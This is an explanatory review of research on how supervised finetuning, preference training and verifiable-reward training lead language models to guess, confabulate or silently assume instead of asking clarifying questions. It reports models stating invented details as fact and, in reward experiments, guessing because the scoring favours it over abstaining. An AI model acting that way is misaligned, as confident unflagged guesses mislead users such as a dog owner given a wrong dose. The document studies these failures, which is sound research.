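# How training on ambiguous requests teaches language models to guess or to ask

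## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can respond

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering requests. People often leave out information that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models hold back when no definite answer is possible, gives this example: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The prescription is for five milligrams of the steroid per kilogram of body weight, so the dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. One worry is that current training contains many confident answers to requests like this, and that models learn from them to make things up.

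An underspecified request lacks a detail that the answer needs, such as a weight, a date or a file. An ambiguous request is an underspecified request with two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists several varieties. "Who was the president?" leaves out the year. "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film, each with a different actress. The dog owner's request is also ambiguous, since she may want the amount per day or per dose.

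A model can respond to her in at least five ways.

| Response | What the model does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | States an invented specific as fact | "Your dog weighs 20 kg, so give her 100 mg." |
| Silent assumption | Answers one reading without telling the user about the choice | "Give her 100 mg." |
| Stated assumption | Answers one reading and names it | "If she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg." |
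| Abstention | Withholds a definite answer | "I can't work out a dose without her weight." |
| Clarifying question | Asks for something that would change the response | "How much does she weigh?" |

The confabulated reply and the silent assumption both give a dose of 100 mg, which is four times the right dose if the dog is a 5 kg terrier. The owner can see that the confabulated weight is wrong, but the bare "100 mg" gives her nothing to check, so the silent assumption may well be more dangerous even though it states nothing false about her dog. A test that counts invented facts can also miss the silent assumption, though it will catch the confabulated reply.

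A question that needs context can easily produce confabulation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters. Kalai and colleagues call this hallucination, a word many researchers use for any confident falsehood. "Confabulation" is sometimes used more strictly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves it for answers given without enough knowledge, which tend to change when the question is repeated.

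A high abstention score doesn't show that a model asks clarifying questions, because Kirichenko and colleagues also count "I don't know" and replies that say nobody can answer the question as abstention. The dog owner could get a dose after answering a clarifying question, but not after a refusal.

Silent responses are very common. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to agents that search the web and write long reports. When they removed every detail they could from one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6%, and gave no indication that anything was missing in the other 74.3%. When they removed only the scope (a place, a period, or a group of patients), the model asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs.

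Stating the assumption did not prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that models tend to notice the gap when it is largest, which would bias the comparison against stated assumptions. That seems right. In any case, a stated assumption lets readers see that the report may answer a different question from theirs, a benefit that a quality score doesn't measure.

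### What a clarifying question can cure

A model that gets the dog's dose wrong may have misunderstood the owner, may have understood her but lacked the dog's weight, or may have had the weight but not known how to calculate the dose. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that these gaps need different treatment. Asking a question generally clears up a misunderstanding, because users can usually say what they meant. It supplies a missing detail only if the user knows it, and an owner without scales may not know the weight. If the model doesn't know a medical fact, asking the owner is useless, and the model should look it up or abstain. More training data could teach the model that fact, but not the weight of a particular dog.

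A model can ask the right question and still give a wrong answer. According to *Prednisolone prescribing practices for dogs in Australia*, vets usually give 2 to 4 mg/kg a day of prednisolone, a close relative of prednisone, to suppress the immune system, and 0.5 to 1 mg/kg a day to treat inflammation. A dose of 5 mg/kg a day is above both ranges. A careful reply would ask for the dog's weight and also ask the owner to check the label, because a model that asked only for the weight might calculate correctly from a misread prescription.

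The gaps are hard to tell apart from the outside because they all lower the chance of a right answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer by summing over readings:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | request)

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks "Who won the US Open?" and means the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won, but the model answers Novak Djokovic. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean the men's or the women's tournament, and the model has a 0.9 chance of knowing either winner. If the model guesses, it has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of giving the answer the user wanted. It might also have a 0.45 chance of correctly answering a clear question about an obscure tournament. Asking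 the user what they mean would raise the chance to 0.9 for the US Open question but wouldn't change it for the clear one. A model therefore can't decide when to ask from a single confidence score.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used this distinction to decide when an agent should ask. An agent shopping for a user who typed "find me a shirt" may have low confidence because hundreds of shirts look alike, which calls for care, or because the user gave no size, which calls for a question. Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed at each step, and made them ask whenever the second rating passed a threshold. The agents were tested on household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. Averaged across five models, they scored 73% higher than agents that gave only one rating on a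 combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise.

### Three stages of training

A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer a request or ask for clarification. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual sequence that turns it into an assistant: supervised finetuning, then preference optimisation and, more recently, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage has its own standard for a good response.

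In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers collect example requests and responses, written by people or by other models, and adjust the model so that each example response becomes more probable, word by word. Whatever response the example contains counts as good. If the example reply to the dog owner is "Give her 100 mg", training makes that reply more probable and other replies, including clarifying questions, less probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the writer of the example knew the dog's weight.

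In preference optimisation, human or model raters choose between two responses to the same request, and training makes the chosen kind of response more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains directly on these pairs. Older methods first train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, then use its predictions as a reward. In both cases, whether training encourages clarifying questions depends on how often raters choose them.

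Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a program. The model attempts tasks, typically in mathematics or programming, and the program checks each final answer and rewards the attempts that pass. A reply that ends in a question has no final answer to check, so under the simplest scoring it gets no reward, while a guess is rewarded if it is correct.

### When asking is worth it

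Asking is not always the right response. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, as Zhang and Choi point out, but it rarely does, and a model that asked which Boston was meant would be tiresome. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, a model can fail by asking questions until the user loses interest, by covering every possibility in one very long answer, or by filling in missing details without telling the user.

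Decision theory has a rule for the choice. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess suits the user, and q the same chance after clarification. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs a penalty L, and asking costs c in the same units. Answering now has the expected score

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

Asking first has the expected score q(1 + L) − L − c. Subtract one from the other and the lone L drops out, so the model should ask when

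(q − p)(1 + L) > c.

With q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, three cases come out as follows.

| p | L | (q − p)(1 + L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | Answer |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.2 | Ask |

The model's knowledge is the same in the second and third rows, and only the penalty for a mistake changes. At these values, the choice changes at L = 1, where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. L is surely above 1 for a drug dose, but probably not for a film recommendation.

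The rule compares asking with answering and leaves out abstaining. If abstaining scores 0, answering beats it only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues use for exams that penalise errors. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model at p = 0.85 has an expected score of 0.5 if it asks, 0.4 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. When the problem is that the model doesn't know a fact, q equals p and the left side of the rule is zero, so asking the user is never better than answering.

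Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a general rule that they trace to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. An agent should ask a question if the expected gain from acting on the reply, compared with acting now, outweighs the burden of asking. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proves a matching condition for robots given unclear instructions. People behave roughly this way too. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had about 120 participants imagine following instructions such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". With two cabinets in the room instead of one, their rated likelihood of asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but a third cabinet did not raise it further. When a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cupboard, the rating rose by another 4 or 5 points,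 less than the rule might suggest.

Zhang and Choi's results suggest realistic values for p and q, though the models are old. On ambiguous trivia questions, weighted towards the readings people most often intend, GPT-3 gave the intended answer 51.8% of the time without clarification and 61.8% with it. If errors carry no penalty, asking every time would be worthwhile only if the penalty for asking were less than a tenth of the reward for a right answer. Another model wrote those clarifications after being given the list of readings, so a model writing its own questions might gain less. Clarification can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which fell from 50.0% to 43.2% on ambiguous sentences for translation.

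A deployed model has to estimate p and q itself, and users seldom state L or c. When L or c is missing, the model largely does what it learned to do in training.

### Three claims about the training data

The example responses in training data may answer underspecified requests as if nothing were missing. The most modest claim about such data is that it makes models answer instead of asking. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model twice, changing only how the example responses treat incomplete requests, and count the questions each version asks.

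A stronger claim is that the data makes models confabulate on ambiguous requests. A drop in clarifying questions would not establish this, because a model can stop asking and make silent assumptions without inventing anything. In Wen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's average quality score on one set of questions fell from 0.610 to 0.215 when details were missing. Yet on the two question sets where they checked citations, the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. One agent was asked about a drug for bleeding but not told that the patients had just had their tonsils out, and it wrote largely about people coughing up blood. An answer can therefore badly miss the intended question even when its sources support its claims, though the check covered only claims with a citation and can't rule out invention elsewhere in the reports.

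The strongest claim is that the data also makes models confabulate on clear requests. A model that had learned to guess the weight of an unknown dog would also make up a birthday for an obscure chemist or a citation for a court case that never happened. Testing this requires clear questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

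## AmbigQA: questions with several answers, and models that notice but do not ask

Question-answering datasets can unintentionally teach models to make assumptions without stating them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), an influential example from Google, paired real searches with answers from Wikipedia. People type vague questions into search engines, but each of the 307,373 training examples records only one annotator's judgment.

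Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had entered within a short time, and kept those for which Google's top five results included a Wikipedia page. An annotator first read the question without the page and marked it good or bad. Bad questions included ambiguous ones, incomprehensible ones and requests for opinions. If the question was good, the annotator read the page, selected the earliest passage that contained the answer and, where possible, picked out a short answer such as a name or a date. If the page had no answer, the annotator said so. The task took 80 seconds on average.

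The first step should have removed the ambiguous questions, but it could catch only those that look ambiguous. "Who won?" is obviously incomplete. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" looks complete unless the reader knows that Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls the first kind of ambiguity surface-detectable and the second knowledge-dependent. Annotators who see only the wording will mostly miss the second kind.

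The next step probably hid the remaining ambiguity, because the annotator saw only one page, chosen by Google's ranking. If that page was about the 2016 film, the answer was Scarlett Johansson, and nothing prompted the annotator to think of another. If it covered both films, the instruction to take the earliest passage determined which answer the annotator gave.

Annotators also disagreed about questions with only one reading. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave some questions to 25 annotators each. When the question was where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 14 chose "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, six wanted something more precise, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer. Experts who checked a sample of the short answers judged a third of them correct but debatable, meaning a reasonable person could accept or doubt them. If a model is trained on only one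 annotation per question, its training data does not record this disagreement.

In 51% of the training examples, the annotator found no passage that answered the question, so the right output is to abstain with "no answer". But systems often learned only from the rest. One of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' baselines worked better when they trained it only on answered questions and had it withhold low-scoring answers afterwards. The open-domain version of the dataset, in which the model answers without being given a page, keeps only questions that have a short answer. Finetuning on those pairs gives a model no examples in which the right response is a question.

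### The same questions, annotated again

In 2020, Sewon Min and colleagues built a dataset called AmbigQA from 14,042 questions in the open-domain version of Natural Questions. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, adding enough detail that only that answer fit. Over half of the questions were ambiguous. In a random sample of 1,000 that Su and Cardie drew for their tests, 575 questions were labeled ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 rewrites each.

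One AmbigQA question is "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?" The listed answers are 28 May 2013 for the television series, 2011 for the stage play, and three dates in 2017 for individual episodes, which hardly anyone would mean by the question. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found a number of such faults. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" counts as ambiguous because the annotators wrote separate rewrites for 2014, 2016 and 2017, though "latest" has only one answer at a time. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" counts as ambiguous because the annotators split it into two questions. Other questions are missing readings or have a wrong answer.

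Tang and colleagues corrected 96 questions by hand and added four of their own to make a cleaner test set, but they did not estimate how common the faults are in the full dataset. The true share of ambiguous questions may therefore be lower than half. Unless it is much lower, a large share of the original training pairs still show a model how to pick one reading without mentioning the others.

### What other datasets offer as the right response

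Once researchers had lists of readings, they could choose a different target for the same question. *ASQA* (2022) has long answers to 6,316 ambiguous questions. Each answer has to contain enough to answer all of the question's AmbigQA rewrites and explain how their answers are related. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced CAmbigNQ, which has a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary. In *ConvAI3* (2020), Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues presented a competition called ClariQ, in which a system had to recognise an ambiguous request and ask a good question instead of answering it. *CLAMBER* (2024) sorts about 12,000 items into types of ambiguity and tests whether models can identify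 and clarify them.

AmbigQA includes the question "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" Jim Steinman wrote and produced the song, and Bonnie Tyler first recorded it. Targets in the style of each dataset would look roughly like this.

| Dataset | Kind of target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One short answer | "Bonnie Tyler" |
| AmbigQA | A rewrite and an answer for each reading | "Who wrote and produced it? Jim Steinman. Who originally recorded it? Bonnie Tyler." |
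| ASQA | One long answer covering the readings | "Jim Steinman wrote and produced the song, which Bonnie Tyler was the first to record." |
| CAmbigNQ, ClariQ | A clarifying question | "Do you mean the songwriter or the singer?" |
| CLAMBER | A label | "Ambiguous" |

For this question the long answer is surely the best, because it is still short enough to read and saves the user a turn. A model trained on such answers learns to cover the possibilities. That works with two or three, but it would work poorly for the dog owner in the previous section, whose dog could have any weight.

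A model trained only on CAmbigNQ's clarifying questions would have the opposite fault and ask too often. Every question in the set is ambiguous, so the model would see no example in which it should simply answer. CAmbigNQ addresses this by making ambiguity detection a separate first task. ClariQ comes closer to teaching a model when to ask, since its human labellers rated how much each search query needed clarification on a scale from 1 to 4. Later work has used AmbigQA with simulated users to train models to make this decision.

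The content of the clarifying question matters too. According to *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, reference questions for surface-detectable ambiguity tend to be generic requests for more context, while those for knowledge-dependent ambiguity offer the user specific interpretations to choose from. Training on many examples of the first kind might well produce a model that asks "Could you clarify?" whenever a request is short.

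A label is least connected to behaviour, because a model can learn to output "ambiguous" without learning what to say to the user. Labelling is also difficult in itself. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) tested seven open models on CLAMBER without any special training, and they correctly classified 53% to 62% of items as needing clarification or not. The best model trained for this task in the paper reached 65%.

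### Judging a question and answering it

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, were among the first to notice that models can recognise ambiguous questions without asking about them. They made 200 pairs of questions by removing a detail from trivia questions, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Two GPT-3 models could tell the two kinds apart after seeing a few labelled examples, but when simply given the questions, they usually answered. They seldom asked a clarifying question even when instructed to do so if a question was ambiguous.

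Su and Cardie repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with harder questions and ten newer models. They used the 1,000 AmbigQA questions and the 2,460 rewrites, which should no longer be ambiguous. They asked each model to answer the question in one setting and to judge whether it was ambiguous in another. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then labelled whether each reply from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They ran everything with and without passages from Wikipedia.

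The table gives their results without passages, in per cent. "Flags" means that the model judged a question ambiguous.

| Model | Flags ambiguous questions | Flags unambiguous questions | Flags rewrites | Answers ambiguous questions | Asks about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 99.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 92.0 | 0.5 |
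| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 97.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 98.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 49.4 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 45.9 | 85.7 | 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and just over 80% of the ambiguous questions. When told to answer those questions, seven answered more than 95% of them, and none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Claude Haiku asked most often, but both it and Qwen2.5-14B asked slightly more often about unambiguous questions than about ambiguous ones (5.4% and 4.9% for Claude Haiku). Noticing ambiguity therefore can't have prompted many of these two models' questions.

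Giving the models passages made them more accurate and even less likely to ask. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. This is worrying for assistants that search the web, because a search nearly always returns something that looks like an answer.

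The judge's labels contain errors. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of ambiguous questions, asked clarifying questions about 0.3% and refused none, so at least 99.2% of its replies were plain answers. The judge, GPT-5 nano, labelled only 91.7% of them as plain answers. These errors are too small to overturn the finding, because even if every reply not labelled a plain answer had been a clarifying question, no model would have asked about more than a fifth of the ambiguous questions.

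### How much the models know

Su and Cardie describe the models as "knowing but not showing". "Not showing" is well supported, but "knowing" is less certain because most of the models also flagged many unambiguous questions as ambiguous.

One way to see the problem is to ask how much a flag tells us. Before GPT-4.1 has judged a question from the sample, the chance that it is ambiguous is 0.575. After a flag, the chance is

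(0.575 × 0.755) / (0.575 × 0.755 + 0.425 × 0.518) ≈ 0.66.

For Claude Sonnet the same calculation gives 0.71, and for Qwen2.5-14B it gives 0.58, so a flag from Qwen2.5-14B carries almost no information. GPT-4's flags are the most informative, at 0.77, but it flagged only 15% of ambiguous questions. A model that asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question would often ask unnecessarily. GPT-4o, for example, would ask for clarification on 62% of the unambiguous questions.

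The rewrites give a sharper test. A model that flags "Who played Annie?" as ambiguous because it knows there are several films should stop flagging the question once someone adds the year. All ten models flagged the rewrites less often than the originals, by 7 to 23 percentage points, so they evidently noticed something about the missing detail. But GPT-4.1 still called more than half of the rewrites ambiguous.

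When the models had passages, the difference between their flag rates for ambiguous and unambiguous questions grew for nine of the ten, but the difference between ambiguous questions and precise rewrites of the same questions shrank for nine of the ten. Su and Cardie suspect that the models respond to superficial cues instead of working out whether the passages leave several readings open. The result for the rewrites fits that explanation, since a passage that mentions three films may make even a precise question look ambiguous.

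Labeling errors in AmbigQA have the opposite effect, making a model's judgments look closer to chance than they are. If "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" is labeled ambiguous, a model that correctly calls it clear loses a point. A model also loses a point if it calls a question ambiguous because of a reading the annotators missed. The models therefore probably detect ambiguity somewhat better than the table suggests.

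The wording of the task may partly explain why the models didn't ask for clarification, but an appendix to Su and Cardie's paper and the failed instruction in CLAM suggest that it isn't the main reason. Su and Cardie told the models to answer the question directly, which ruled out a clarifying question. The appendix gives accuracy for a run labelled "refuse if ambiguous", in which the models were presumably allowed to decline. GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell only from 53.2% to 52.0%, far less than it would have if the model had declined every question that it flagged elsewhere. Claude Haiku's fell further, from 43.7% to 35.7%, so permission may have made some difference to that model.

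All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, although the paper is inconsistent about which Claude models it tested. Its text names 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, while its appendix lists Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, by asking it to list every plausible answer to a question. On their corrected version of AmbigQA, 79% of the answers it listed were right on average, and the lists contained 69% of the answers it could give when asked about each reading separately. On 100 questions with a single answer, its list matched the reference exactly 84 times, compared with 48 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

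GPT-5.5 thus rarely invented extra readings for clear questions, which looks like an improvement on GPT-4.1, which flagged half of them as ambiguous. But listing answers is a different task from judging ambiguity, and Tang and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-5.5 asks for clarification when the prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. The closest evidence for a 2026 model comes from Wen and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-5.4 seldom asked for missing details. Models probably still notice ambiguity more often than they ask about it, even if they have become better at noticing.

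### Signals inside the model

A prompt that asks a model to judge a question may itself introduce the idea of ambiguity. Researchers can avoid this by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that property, whether or not the model mentions it.

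In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key number. The prompt told the models not to introduce assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Even so, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, and the best of the five, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54.2%.

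In some failures, the model added information that was not in the problem. When asked how much a customer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model included a $9.99 shipping charge. The problems are edited versions of published ones, so the model may have reproduced a charge from an original in its training data, but it still presented the figure as given. In other failures, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of text), sometimes after writing that information was missing.

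Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on. By the end, they classified more than 80% of the problems correctly for most of the models, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written that something is missing, and the probe may be picking up the effects of those words. If so, the knowledge is stated in the chain of thought and absent only from the final answer. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained correctly, but the request already implied that the problem was unanswerable.

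Stronger evidence comes from putting the signal to use. Liu and colleagues monitored it while the models were reasoning and encouraged them to abstain when it indicated an unanswerable problem. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. None of the five models lost more than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on answerable problems. If the intervention had just made the models more likely to abstain on any problem, they would have declined many more of those too. The experiment used math problems with missing numbers. Ambiguous trivia might be harder, because a model must have learned about the 1967 film before it can represent the question as ambiguous.

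### Readings that the model doesn't know

Tang and colleagues make this dependence on knowledge part of the definition. They write W(x) for the set of correct answers to a question x under all its readings, and M(x) for the subset that a particular model can supply. For the question about the snake in The Jungle Book, W(x) contains Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson. If a model knows only the 2016 film, M(x) contains only Johansson. Under their rule, a model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it has one member, and ask if it has two or more.

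Estimating M(x) begins with asking the model six times to list plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" The model then answers the new question ten times. An answer counts as known if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times. This check removes many wrong answers, especially for small models, but it can't remove mistakes the model makes consistently.

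The definition justifies only some of the models' failures to ask in Su and Cardie's tests. GPT-4.1 could answer every rewrite correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions, and the best model, Claude Sonnet, for 21.6%, so in many cases a clarifying question might have led to a reading the model could not answer correctly. But GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions, far below the share for which it could answer every rewrite.

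The rule for a single known answer is also too generous. A user who means the 1967 film and is told "Scarlett Johansson" gets a wrong answer, even if the model didn't know about the older film. Saying "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would at least reveal the mismatch. A model may also know that there are two films but not who was in one of them, a case that Tang and colleagues explicitly leave out. If such a model can search, it should ask which film the user means and then look up the cast.

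Yang and colleagues instead measure ambiguity by how much models disagree. They put a request to five models, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all five models agree and about 0.50 if one model's answer differs from the other four. Their threshold is 0.45, so one differing answer is enough for a request to count as needing clarification.

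Models can also disagree because one of them has a fact wrong, or because a request has many good answers even when it is clear, such as a request for gift ideas. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether anything was missing from the request, and a further model settle conflicts. A model finetuned on labels from disagreement alone made the right decision on 48.6% of CLAMBER items, compared with 62.0% when finetuned on labels from the full procedure.

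### Why noticing doesn't lead to asking

When a model can list the other readings of a question on request, ignorance of them can't explain why it didn't ask which one was meant. Kuhn and colleagues suggested in 2022 that pretraining and finetuning data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions. A model trained on such data could recognise an ambiguous question but would have seen hardly any examples of asking for clarification. Datasets like Natural Questions fit this account well, since they contain thousands of ambiguous questions and no clarifying ones.

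Su and Cardie put more weight on rewards. They think raters prefer replies that seem helpful, and a model learns not to express doubt when doing so lowers its reward. The two explanations call for different remedies, because adding clarifying questions to the finetuning data would help little if a later stage of training penalised them. Neither group trained a model to test its explanation. Their experiments compare how finished models behave under different prompts, which can reveal the gap but can't show which stage of training produced it.

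## Finetuning on answers the model cannot predict: the experiments of Kang and colleagues

To find out whether training data teaches a model to guess, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using questions that the pretrained model couldn't answer correctly. Their experiments show what a model learns when it is trained to give answers it can't predict from the question or from its pretraining. An ambiguous request can put a model in much the same position, though the questions in these experiments were clear. The main model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, and tests on Mistral 7B gave similar results.

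### The blind guess

Suppose a finetuning example asks where a little-known chemist was born, and nothing in the pretrained model connects the chemist with the town given as the answer. Training still makes the town's name more probable. With enough repetition, the model can memorise the pair. Well before that, it can reduce its loss (the error that training minimises) by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like and producing an answer of that kind.

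Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". It is the single distribution over responses, P, with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

P_unf(y) = argmin over P of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target response or a reward. The formula does not include the question, so it gives the same guess for every unfamiliar question.

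In supervised finetuning, the loss on an example is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the target. If response y is the target in a fraction f(y) of the unfamiliar examples, the average loss is −Σ f(y) log P(y), which is lowest when P(y) = f(y). A model that cannot predict the individual answers therefore does best by matching the proportions in the data. Suppose the target is B for half of a set of multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it spreads its probability evenly over A to D, the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and if it puts all its probability on B, the loss is infinite.

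Kang and colleagues hypothesised that models learn this guess during finetuning and then fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. The fallback does not follow from the formula, because it depends on how the model generalises. The 2024 version of the paper does cite a precedent from earlier work, in which the outputs of neural networks without pretraining drifted towards a constant value as inputs became less like the training data. That constant depends on the whole training set, whereas Kang and colleagues hypothesised that a finetuned language model's fallback depends only on the unfamiliar examples.

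A model that is "blind" to the missing fact can still use the rest of the question. If it cannot predict where the chemist was born, it will presumably still answer with a place and not a year.

### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers. To measure familiarity, they showed the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.7. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled twelve answers and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

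These cut-offs are loose. A question that the model answers correctly five times out of twelve counts as unfamiliar, though the model knows something about it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and that they say little about partly familiar ones.

They then finetuned copies of the model on data that differed only in the targets.

| Questions | Targets for unfamiliar examples | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
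|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Approached an even spread over A to D |
| MMLU | B half the time, C half the time | Approached half B, half C |
| TriviaQA | The true answers | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | True answers, with "I don't know" placed at random across all examples | No change in how often the model abstained |

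The half-B, half-C result is the most informative, because nobody would expect a model to develop that preference by itself. The model still favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar it moved towards B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D. All four letters were equally common in the familiar examples, so it can only have learned this preference from the unfamiliar ones.

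The model finetuned on true TriviaQA answers still gave false answers. That alone proves little, since the pretrained model also got most of the unfamiliar questions wrong. But with the same questions and training procedure, changing the target on the unfamiliar examples to "I don't know" turned many of the wrong answers into abstentions.

The model with randomly placed labels saw as many "I don't know" responses as the other model, but it abstained about as often on questions it knew as on questions it didn't. General hesitancy from seeing thousands of these responses therefore can't explain why the other model abstained selectively. For selective abstention, the labels had to coincide with unfamiliar questions, and the pretrained model had to have some internal sign of unfamiliarity that training could link to the labels.

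### Guessing and abstaining for reward

In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess is the behaviour with the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model could also abstain by choosing a fifth option, E, on MMLU or by saying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. Abstaining earned −3 in one version of the experiment and 0 in the other.

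A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

This is more than −3 and less than 0. A model should therefore guess if abstaining loses as many points as a mistake, and abstain if abstaining loses none. The trained models did so as MMLU questions became less familiar. The model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random, and the model that lost nothing chose E.

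On TriviaQA, a blind guess is hardly ever right. If one guess in a hundred is right, the expected reward for guessing is −2.95, only 0.05 higher than the reward of −3 for abstaining. Yet the model trained with that penalty for abstaining also guessed.

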